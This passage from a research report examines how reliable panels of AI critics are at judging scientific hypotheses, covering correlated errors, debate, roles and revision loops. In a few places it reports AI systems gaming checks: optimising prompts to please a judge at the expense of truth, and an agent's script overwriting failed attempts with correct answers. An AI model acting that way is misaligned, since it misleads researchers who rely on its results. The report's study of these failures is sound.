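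Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also found that models predicted other models' answers better than they identified the truth. When the researchers gave different models random strings and asked for random outputs, the models still produced correlated outputs. A random string has no right answer, so shared knowledge can't explain the correlation. The models must share some habits unrelated to facts, and such habits could also make critics agree about a hypothesis. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, concludes more cautiously that polling usually does not make answers more truthful, though agreement may still be a useful warning sign that a question needs checking.

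### Better models and the same wrong answers

The correlation φ measures whether two judges fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures whether they also give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

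More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes. The paper's regression for the first leaderboard predicts that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation less accurate. Being from the same company added only 2 percentage points.

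Because better models make fewer mistakes overall, they don't necessarily make more joint mistakes. Their errors may also coincide because the questions they still get wrong have a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Still, a laboratory that upgrades all its critics should not expect the panel to become more independent.

Ding's exploratory check across companies fits this pattern. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, compared with about 5 expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models missed 6 of the 46 questions, mostly with confidence, in that each model tended to repeat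 the same wrong answer when asked again. However, the answer key may be wrong on at least one of these 6 questions.

Part of the agreement may come from the layout of the questions. Ding found that GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only 16% of the time, although D was correct a quarter of the time, and it kept avoiding D after Ding shuffled the options. Hypothesis rankings have a similar weakness. In Ke and colleagues' comparisons, the candidate shown first had a clear advantage. If every critic sees two hypotheses in the same order, they may all prefer the same one partly because of that order. Showing each pair in both orders is an easy precaution.

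The newest measurement comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The vote gave equal weight to eight models that scored below 73%, so a panel of only the strongest models might have done better.

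Unanimous answers were right more often here than in Kohli's test. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so at most 5% of the unanimous answers were wrong. But the sample is small, so the true rate could be about 10%, and the models agreed on only a third of the questions. Of the five questions that every model got wrong, two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, two were ambiguous or concerned disputed law, and one referred to a document that the models had not received. Critics of a hypothesis can likewise all be wrong if the decisive result is unpublished or missing from the background summary they all receive.

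### When every model fails

Chen measures the share of questions, β, that every model gets wrong. No method that picks one of the models' own answers, including any form of voting, can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of Chen's 330 mathematics problems, so the limit there is 94.8%.

For an accept/reject panel judging false hypotheses, β is the panel's false-acceptance rate under a unanimity rule.

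| Task | Questions | Every model wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 | up to 3% |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

The last two rows use questions from the same test. On the 79 questions that the models answered in both formats, removing the answer options raised the number that every model missed from none to ten. Chen attributes this to lucky guesses, since at least one model in a large pool will usually guess the right option, but none will guess a written answer. An accept/reject vote makes lucky guesses even easier, so a large panel might unanimously approve few false hypotheses, but acceptance by a critic that guesses is no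 evidence that a hypothesis is true.

Chen also shows why extra critics stop helping. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. With *m* models,

$$\beta = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

If π is 5% and α is 20%, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of questions and five are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%. The bell-curve model that predicts joint failure from pairwise correlations has no such floor. In Chen's mathematics data, its prediction was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Most hypothesis panels have three to nine critics, so the underestimate should be smaller for them.

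Kohli's formula uses the ordinary correlation between right/wrong results, but a bell-curve model for predicting unanimous errors needs that correlation converted first. Chen initially used it unconverted, which made the underestimate look 32-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

### From test questions to hypotheses

None of these studies used open research hypotheses. Every question had an answer the researchers could check, and many were about things people already know. AlphaNLI has the most similar format, since the judges choose the likelier explanation, but its stories are about everyday life. The forecasting questions are the closest in substance because the models could not have learned the answers in training, and the vote on those questions was no better than chance. That test was small and used open-weight models that were not the strongest available even when it was published.

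Most of the other models are out of date too. Chen's pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but Kohli's strongest judges were from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on all of these tests, but the leaderboard results give some reason to doubt that their remaining mistakes coincide less.

Correlations on hypotheses could be higher or lower than on test questions. Critics that lack decisive information about a hypothesis may all rely on the same cue, such as how well it fits the published literature, and approve the same plausible but false ideas. Or their verdicts may become erratic, which would lower the correlation but also make each vote less informative. Both seem likely to happen, depending on the field, so 2.18 should not be applied to a panel of biomedical critics.

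A laboratory can measure its own panel using hypotheses it already knows to be true or false. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 items. For accept/reject critics, the laboratory should calculate the correlation separately for false hypotheses, because an overly lenient critic makes most of its mistakes on them. Kohli suggests treating a panel's results with caution if its effective number is less than half its size. That rule is too lenient for small panels, since three judges with a correlation of 0.391 would pass with an effective number of only 1.7.

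The effective number of independent opinions is most useful for deciding whether to pay for another critic. Estimating the error rate of unanimous approval still requires an audit.

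## Whether a single critic can recognise a flawed or false hypothesis

Even critics with fully independent errors make a poor panel if each approves most bad hypotheses. Several recent studies have measured how often a single critic approves a bad hypothesis.

### SoundnessBench

The largest of these tests concerns soundness, meaning whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as high and those with 2 or less as low, and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal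 by copying out the hypothesis and the planned experiments without the results. After the extracted statements were checked against the original papers, 1,099 proposals remained, of which 641 were high-soundness and 458 low-soundness.

Twelve models read each hypothesis and plan, wrote a justification and gave a verdict of "high" or "low". On average, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. When a stricter prompt told them to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the weak proposals, but only 36.2% of the sound ones.

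Individual models differed widely from these averages. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6% of the weak proposals, more than any other model, while Llama 3.3 70B rejected 2.0%. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals, which made it useless as a critic, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved. A prompt that works well for one critic can therefore make another useless, and changing a prompt can change a panel's error rate as much as replacing a model.

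The next table applies the earlier odds formula to these rates. The last two columns are this report's own calculations. They assume a pool in which 20% of proposals are sound, and they concern soundness, not truth.

| Critic and prompt | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | One approval multiplies the odds by | Chance of soundness after three independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
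| Average of 12 models, standard | 74.0% | 91.8% | 1.24 | 32% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 19.9% | 36.2% | 1.82 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, standard | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.01 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.35 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 27.8% | 66.4% | 2.39 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 35.4% | 74.6% | 2.11 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | no approvals | – |

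Even nine independent approvals from average critics under the standard prompt would raise the probability that a proposal is sound only from 20% to about 63%. Real critics make some of the same mistakes, so nine of their approvals would raise it less. Approvals under the strict prompt are stronger evidence, but they are rare. Three independent critics with the average approval rates under that prompt would all approve fewer than 5% of the sound proposals.

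Under the standard prompt, the average model rejected 26.0% of weak proposals and 8.2% of sound ones, so one rejection divides the odds that a proposal is sound by about three. A rejection from Claude Opus 4.6 divides them by ten. A laboratory could use that model to discard 28% of its weak proposals while losing only 3% of its sound ones. This makes the model useful for filtering proposals but poor at certifying them, since it would fail to reject the other 72% of weak proposals.

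Ho and colleagues also tried rules that ignore a proposal's content. One used only length, with a cut-off halfway between the average lengths of the weak and the sound proposals. It approved 41.5% of the weak proposals and 63.3% of the sound ones, so a sound proposal was about 1.5 times as likely to be approved. The rule's approvals were slightly better evidence than the average model's, but the models' rejections were about twice as informative as the rule's.

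### Are the labels to blame?

ICLR's reviewers saw complete papers, including the results, so they may have marked some down for faults that nobody could find in the proposal alone. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models had seen, with one researcher per proposal. Of these 327, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those that the ICLR reviewers' labels marked as weak. The reviewers' extra information therefore doesn't fully explain the approval bias.

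The odds depend on whose labels are used, however. The models approved 91.1% of the proposals that the researchers called sound and 83.5% of those that the reviewers called sound. With the researchers' labels, one approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by 1.4, and nine independent approvals would raise a 20% probability to about 84%. The published rates imply that the researchers and reviewers agreed on only about 260 of the 327 proposals, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

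Access to the literature did not remove the bias either. ScholarEval, an evaluator that searches for related papers and scores each method in a proposal from 0 to 10, approved every proposal at a cut-off of 6 and nearly every one at 7. At a cut-off of 8, it still approved 65.7% of the weak proposals and 73.3% of the sound ones. On these figures, its approval is almost no evidence that a proposal is sound, since it was only 1.1 times as likely to approve a sound proposal as a weak one.

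### Noticing a flaw and approving anyway

The models' verdicts depend on the content of the proposals. Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measurements in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

Models approved some proposals with subtler flaws, in some cases after noticing the problem. One weak proposal claimed that a speech system trained on sound and video would be cheaper to run if it used sound alone, but the plan didn't include measuring cost. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission but approved the proposal anyway, giving more weight to its familiar datasets and comparisons. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might cover cost implicitly.

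The evidence here gives little support to the common explanation that such leniency comes from training chatbots to be agreeable. A version of Qwen3.5-35B without that training approved 81.0% of the weak proposals, and the version with it approved 80.8%. Size did not help in that family either, since approvals rose from 69.0% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 80.8% for the 35-billion one. This is only one family of models, though, and GPT-5.4's results show that a critic need not be lenient.

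### Published hypotheses, true or false

SoundnessBench leaves open whether a critic can tell that a hypothesis is false. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times, using GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80%, but GPT-5 mini identified as false only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies did not support.

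Always answering "true" would have done about as well as GPT-5 mini. The model was right on 80% of all the hypotheses but only 16.4% of the unsupported ones, which is possible only if at least 76% of the hypotheses had support. That strategy would therefore have scored at least 76%, and would have matched or beaten GPT-5 mini unless the model got more than 96% of the supported hypotheses right. Cicek and colleagues put its accuracy at 60% after adjusting for chance, but that adjustment assumes that a guess is right half the time. A "true" from GPT-5 mini multiplied the odds that a hypothesis had support by at most 1.2.

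The ten repetitions also work as a small test of unanimity. GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9%. When its ten answers agreed, they were still wrong 16% of the time, compared with 20% for single answers.

Two things limit what this study shows. A hypothesis that one experiment failed to support may still be true, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge, and GPT-5 mini was a small, free model, well below the best available even in 2025. In *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's press release about the study, Cicek reports comparable results from other AI tools but gives no figures.

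A much smaller study in medicine found a similar result. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 17 hypotheses of the form "one condition causes another", which four clinicians had already assessed. Eleven had support, so always answering "yes" would have scored 11 out of 17. Five of the eight models scored 12. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 14 and rejected three of the six unsupported hypotheses. The rejection rates are very rough because there were only six unsupported hypotheses, and most of the models were old when the study appeared.

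Ahmed and colleagues also asked the models for up to three papers in support of each "yes". Only 28 of the 48 papers that Gemini Pro cited existed, and none of Mistral's 46 did. Someone therefore has to check the references before treating an approval that cites them as better grounded than one without any.

### Picking the real hypothesis from a list

Approval bias should matter less in a ranking, because the critic cannot rank every hypothesis first. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* tested ranking on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, the critic received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, one of them the paper's own. GPT-5 ranked the paper's own hypothesis first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top five 41.7% of the time, compared with 31% by chance.

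Seven much smaller open-weight models did better without giving any opinion. The hypothesis whose text was most predictable to each model was counted as its choice. By the standard measure of predictability, the models chose the paper's own hypothesis 33% of the time on average. The best result, 53.1%, came from a model with one billion parameters, but it was the highest of 14 combinations of model and scoring method, so it probably overstates that model's ability.

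All seven models chose the right hypothesis on the same 167 papers. If each had a one-in-three chance of being right and they erred independently, that would have happened on about one paper. Some papers were surely easier than others, but the models may also have responded to the same superficial cue. For example, the real hypotheses may read better than the alternatives because experts wrote them. A hypothesis counted as "right" only because the researchers pursued it, and nobody showed the other 15 to be false.

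### Finding planted errors

Other researchers plant an error in a scientific paper and ask a model to find it. The model's answer is easier to score than a verdict on a hypothesis because the researchers know exactly what is wrong. This approach began partly because real examples were scarce. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark by Son and colleagues, used 91 real errors in 83 papers, and people had to identify and check each error by hand.

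*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, producing 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models then listed up to ten suspect passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, listing the error for 39.1% of papers and ranking it first for 9.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed it for 21.5%.

These scores are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues discarded any error that looked too easy or that the model that planted it could find again, and only 7% of the errors GPT-5 planted survived. The benchmark therefore measures performance on errors that remain after a strong model's first check, and ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch.

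Later tests with newer models support this. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 71 of 100 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, which caught 59. The general-purpose models together caught 91. That is encouraging for a unanimity rule, because one objection is enough to block approval. But a critic that lists many suspected errors will also object to good papers, so somebody has to decide which objections count. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 typically listed nine suspect passages per paper.

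*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers and found that detection rates varied widely by type of error. GPT-5.5, in its best set-up, caught 72.7% of general errors in the astrophysics papers and 84.4% in the machine-learning ones. No system caught more than 26.7% of the faulty citations in the astrophysics papers, except one that had to open the cited papers, which caught 46.7%. Detection rates also varied widely by set-up. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 72.2% of all errors in the machine-learning papers in one set-up and 43.9% in another.

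Instructions matter for weaker models as well. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open-weight models on 145 errors. Prompting them to verify the manuscript raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model ever noticed that a paper had reversed the direction of a trend.

### Do stronger critics close the gap?

Most of the critics above are at least one generation old, so people who trust panels can fairly argue that better models will approve fewer bad hypotheses. The newest tests partly support this argument.

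In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from highly rated machine-learning papers and made a second version of each with one flaw in its method. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. A model saw each pair in both orders and scored only if it picked the sounder version both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, the newer Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Fable 5 scored 79.6%, excluding the items it refused to answer. People with graduate training judged that about 86% of the items contained a real flaw, so some of the remaining error may come from faulty items.

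However, critics of research hypotheses rarely have a corrected version to compare with. When each model scored the two versions separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound one the higher score only 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and no model did better. Ebadian and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by removing items that several models had found easy.

As in SoundnessBench, the models often named the flaw and then excused it. One model preferred a flawed design because it disclosed that information had leaked into the training data, and others took extra detail or common practice as a sign of rigour. Treating detail as rigour is a worrying habit in a critic of machine-written hypotheses, which tend to be detailed. BioDisco's refiner, for example, raised its hypothesis's score by adding named proteins. Telling the models that one design contained a flaw improved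 their results, as did giving them a separate review of each design.

Models do far better when they are given the evidence. *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, to check scientific claims against evidence from papers, and judged 96.2% of pairs of claims correctly on its development data. An untested hypothesis has no such evidence.

The best case for stronger critics comes from *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026). Yang and Shi used two public tables that record how every neural network in a fixed set performed, so they could check any hypothesis about those networks exactly. A typical hypothesis was that a certain change to a network helps less when another part is missing. There were 1,740 possible hypotheses about the first table, 198 of them true, and 296 about the second, 41 of them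 true. Four models rated every hypothesis without seeing the tables. Each score below is an AUC, the chance that a true hypothesis gets a higher rating than a false one.

| Model | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The two largest models are far better critics than the two smaller ones. This report's own rough calculation assumes that ratings of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.91 then allows a cut-off that approves 83% of true hypotheses and 17% of false ones, and three independent approvals would raise a 20% chance of truth to about 97%. With Opus 5's 68.8% on single proposals, three approvals would raise a 20% chance of soundness to only about 57%. Even that is an overestimate, because the 68.8% comes from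 comparing the scores of near-identical proposals.

So the answer depends heavily on the task. Yang and Shi's tables have been public for about five years, and the literature on what makes neural networks work is large, so a model could have learned the general patterns. It would have much less published work to draw on when judging a hypothesis about an obscure receptor. Most of the possible hypotheses in the tables were also ones no researcher would propose, whereas a panel of critics judges candidates that a generator has already selected for plausibility.

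That selection can remove most of a critic's ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Sonnet 5.5's ratings separated the two reasonably well across all 1,740 hypotheses, but on those that Sonnet itself had drafted for one experiment, their AUC was 0.51, no better than chance. The model presumably already found even its false drafts believable. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a critic can judge its own model's ideas.

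Yang and Shi also had an AI system rewrite the generator's instructions to raise the novelty and quality scores given by an Opus judge. The scores rose, but the share of hypotheses that were true fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the generator and the table. The new instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis as too obvious, and those were the kinds most often true. This was a single optimisation run, and the judge did not score truth. A strong critic that rates truth directly might be harder to exploit, but the experiment did not test one in that role.

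## Whether discussion, assigned roles or tools make agreement more reliable

A laboratory whose critics make the same mistakes can try having them discuss a hypothesis before voting, take on different roles, send it back for revision, or check it with software. The evidence is strongest for software checks, but they suit only some hypotheses.

### Discussion before the vote

Critics that read one another's opinions can learn of flaws they had missed, but they can also drop a correct objection because the others disagree. Like the followers of Goldman's guru, a critic that always joins the majority adds no evidence by agreeing.

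In the earlier example, the unanimous approvals of three independent critics were true 87% of the time. If the critics discuss the hypothesis before voting, and a critic in the minority always gives way, every 2–1 vote in favour becomes 3–0. A unanimous vote then carries no more information than a majority vote, and only 53% of unanimous approvals are true.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and try again for three rounds. In a control, the copies reconsidered their own answers just as often without seeing the others'. They tested three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. Compared with a majority vote on the first answers, debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by 0.5 points, which could be chance, for the third. Unanimous wrong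 answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than in the control. Groups that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

Longer debates removed almost all independence. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. Under the formula Kohli used, the three debating copies counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, and the three isolated copies counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

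Batra and colleagues also interrupted copies that were about to change their answers. In debate, 49% to 65% of them would already have given the new answer after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own, compared with 13% to 35% in the control. A transcript full of reasons is therefore weak evidence that the critics thought the question through. In one model, though, the reasoning in a message influenced the copies about twice as much as the bare answer, so they were not just following the majority.

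*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several debate formats with plain voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. With Qwen2.5-7B, single answers were right 72.1% of the time, the best debate format reached 73.8%, and a majority vote without debate reached 76.9%. Nearly all of voting's advantage over debate came from an arithmetic test, and without that test the two tied at about 73%. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting was ahead with or without the arithmetic test.

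Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. Reading another copy's answer adds a ball of that colour. If *p* is a copy's belief in the correct answer after round *t*, and all the copies start out alike, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{round } t-1] = p_{t-1}$$

In one model of debate, discussion can move the group towards or away from the truth, but on average it does neither. The model assumes that copies of an LLM count each other's opinions without weighing the reasons. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a rival theory, in which debate beats voting if at least one message points strongly to the right answer and the other participants can recognise it.

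The experiments give that rival theory limited support. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of a model that corrected their own work alone did at least as well on hard general-knowledge questions as copies that debated, and that irrelevant messages helped as much as relevant ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a correct majority almost always kept the right answer, while models differed widely in their ability to break away from a wrong majority. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that, with equal compute, debate does better at some budgets and repeated sampling does better at others. Most of these tests used copies of one small model, so stronger or more varied panels may do better. A laboratory can avoid most of the risk by recording every critic's vote before discussion and using the discussion only to collect objections.

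### One model in several roles

Many systems prompt one model to play several critics, such as a sceptic, a methodologist and a literature checker. The roles can direct attention to different flaws, so the methodologist may notice a missing control group that the sceptic never mentions. But all three critics share any false beliefs that the model picked up in training. The literature checker has different evidence only if it can search the literature.

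*SynthAVE* (2026) measured how much a new prompt adds to a panel of LLM judges. The panel used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Three judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes if they share a family and 1.8 if they don't. All 21 were equivalent to 2.6, although the panel still beat every individual judge. Kohli's effective number also barely moved when the prompts changed.

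The closest test to real hypotheses comes from a company that predicts the results of A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and records which version sells more. Each prediction is a small hypothesis that an experiment checks. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) reports that judges with different prompts or models agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) but only slightly with the actual results (about 0.2), and that sixteen votes gave about as much information as two.

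Dooskin then ran the panel on 109 new tests. The panel was unanimous on 33 and right on 25 of those, but always picking the newer page would have been right on 31. An earlier run had also covered 31 of the unanimous verdicts, and the two runs agreed on all of them. The unanimous verdicts were still no better than chance, though 33 cases are too few to be sure. Several of the wrong verdicts followed popular beliefs about web design. In one case, all 36 votes across the two runs went to an interactive sign-up process, but the plain form won.

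Roles also change how lenient a critic is. In *PeerCheck* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave papers its top rating of 8 more than half the time when it played a PhD student or a professor, while GPT-4o was most generous as an industry expert. Disagreement between two roles can therefore reflect the wording of their prompts. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues found that prompt wording also affects judgments of novelty. Removing a warning against trivial ideas raised one model's score on their test by 12.7 points and lowered another's by 8.2.

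Some evidence favours assigning roles. In *InnoEval* (2026), the evaluation of research ideas became markedly worse without personalised evaluators. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of a model roles such as doctor and psychologist, the accuracy of their majority vote on medical questions rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. Roles made no real difference in school mathematics. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes a protein-design team whose separate reviewer agent helped but shared the other agents' assumptions. These findings suggest that roles are more useful for finding objections than for counting approvals.

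A reviewing role can even do harm if a team needs the reviewer's approval before it can check an answer. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to teams of three agents. Some teams had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, while in others all three agents had the same general instructions. The roles did not improve the teams' first submitted answers. In both versions, the third agent had to approve an answer before the team could submit it to an evaluator that knew the solution. Reviewers often refused, so their teams received fewer corrections. With one model, requiring the team to submit an answer in every round raised the share of initially wrong answers it fixed from 19.8% to 61.3%. Experiments cost far more than these evaluations did, but a laboratory with very strict critics may likewise miss results that would have corrected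 its ideas.

### Rewriting until the critics approve

Most hypothesis systems use critics to improve hypotheses as well as to judge them. In October 2026, Byun, Wang and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and the drug company Merck published *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, an audit of this process in a system that explains unexpected laboratory findings. One agent proposes a chain of causes, a critic attacks it, and the proposer revises it. Both agents use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

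For each of four confidential cases, Byun and colleagues fixed five opening hypotheses and ran the rest of the process five times each with no critique, one round of critique and up to five rounds. Another model then judged whether matching hypotheses from two runs described the same mechanism. The researchers subtracted the variation between reruns with identical settings. Going from no critique to one round changed the mechanism in an extra 34.5% of pairs, while going from one round to up to five changed it in only an extra 1.3%.

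The proposer conceded 61% of the critic's 332 demands and defended its position on 27%. The critique also made the results much less repeatable. Reruns without it always ended with the same mechanisms, but after one round of critique, 58% to 76% of the corresponding hypotheses differed between reruns. More than one mechanism can contribute to a finding, but variation this large suggests the critic was not steering the proposer towards one right answer.

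Byun and colleagues had no experimental results for these hypotheses, so they could not tell whether critique made them more accurate. Their measurements also depend on the judge's prompt. When they replaced the first step of a causal chain, the judge labeled the mechanism different in 38% to 96% of cases across prompts. A smaller study, *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect* (Rodríguez Álvarez, 2026), found no general advantage for eight rounds of criticism over simple self-revision, though it also relied on a model to score feasibility.

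Revision can also invalidate an audit. Suppose a panel approves 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones in first drafts. From 1,000 candidates, 200 of them true, it approves 160 true and 80 false. The generator then rewrites the other 760 to answer the critics' objections, perhaps by adding detail, softening a claim or removing the sentence they attacked. Suppose also that rewriting doesn't change whether a hypothesis is true, and that the panel still approves 80% of the true ones each time.

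| Rewrites allowed | True approved | False approved, if 10% of false rewrites pass | Share of approvals that are wrong | False approved, if 20% of false rewrites pass | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 80 | 33% | 80 | 33% |
| 1 | 192 | 152 | 44% | 224 | 54% |
| 2 | 198 | 217 | 52% | 339 | 63% |
| 5 | 200 | 375 | 65% | 564 | 74% |

With a pass rate of 10%, the critics are no easier to fool than before, but each false hypothesis gets up to six chances. The panel therefore approves 47% of the false hypotheses, although the audit measured 10%. With a pass rate of 20%, the generator has learned from the objections what the critics overlook, and the panel approves about 70%. False hypotheses with obvious faults keep failing until a rewrite hides the fault from every critic, so the approved set fills up with errors that all the critics miss.

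Revision would do less damage if the generator replaced rejected ideas with new ones. If every rewrite were a new hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true, the share of wrong approvals would stay at 33%. It would fall only if critique led the generator to ideas that were more often true, and Byun and colleagues could not determine whether it does. There is reason to doubt it, because optimisation in Yang and Shi's experiment made hypotheses more appealing to a judge but less often true.

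A laboratory that uses revision should therefore audit final versions, after the same number of rewrites it allows in normal use. It can also keep a second panel whose objections the generator never sees. That panel will still miss any fault in a blind spot it shares with the first, and using different model families reduces this overlap only slightly.

### Running the code

Software can give critics evidence they did not already have. The largest demonstration is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. Maier (2026) describes in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* how 936 AI agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. In most of the studies, agents trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

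Agents that read only the text were poor referees. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. The agent that edited the journal said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They did not raise the objection to 6 corrected drafts and 5 faulty ones, so its absence was almost worthless as evidence that a draft had been corrected.

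Checks that involved reading or running code worked much better. The editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found that answers had leaked into the test. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant. Another editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The main conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 criticisms the referees had rated major and 24 of the 120 they had rated minor.

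A rerun gives stronger evidence than another critic's approval because its result does not depend on what the critics learned in training. Suppose a rerun reproduces 98% of correctly reported results and 5% of misreported ones. A successful rerun then multiplies the odds that the report is correct by about 20, no matter how many critics have already approved it. In the earlier example with correlated critics, a second approval multiplied the odds by less than 2.

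But a rerun shows only that the program produces the reported number, and a script that overwrites failures will overwrite them again. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five AI-written studies and reproduced all their numbers, yet four needed major revision, mostly because of how they interpreted the results. In one, scrambled data changed the outcome as much as the real data did. Misinterpretation also appeared among the 936 studies, where 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect presented this as proof that no effect existed.

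Automatic checks also miss a lot. The tool in *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the numbers in AI-written papers with the underlying result files. Its recall is only about one third, so a paper it doesn't flag may still contain errors. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the 936 agents produced more rigorous research than humans, based on the judgments of two Gemini models that read only the text. Elsewhere in the same study, all 21 text-only judges failed a basic test with scrambled words.

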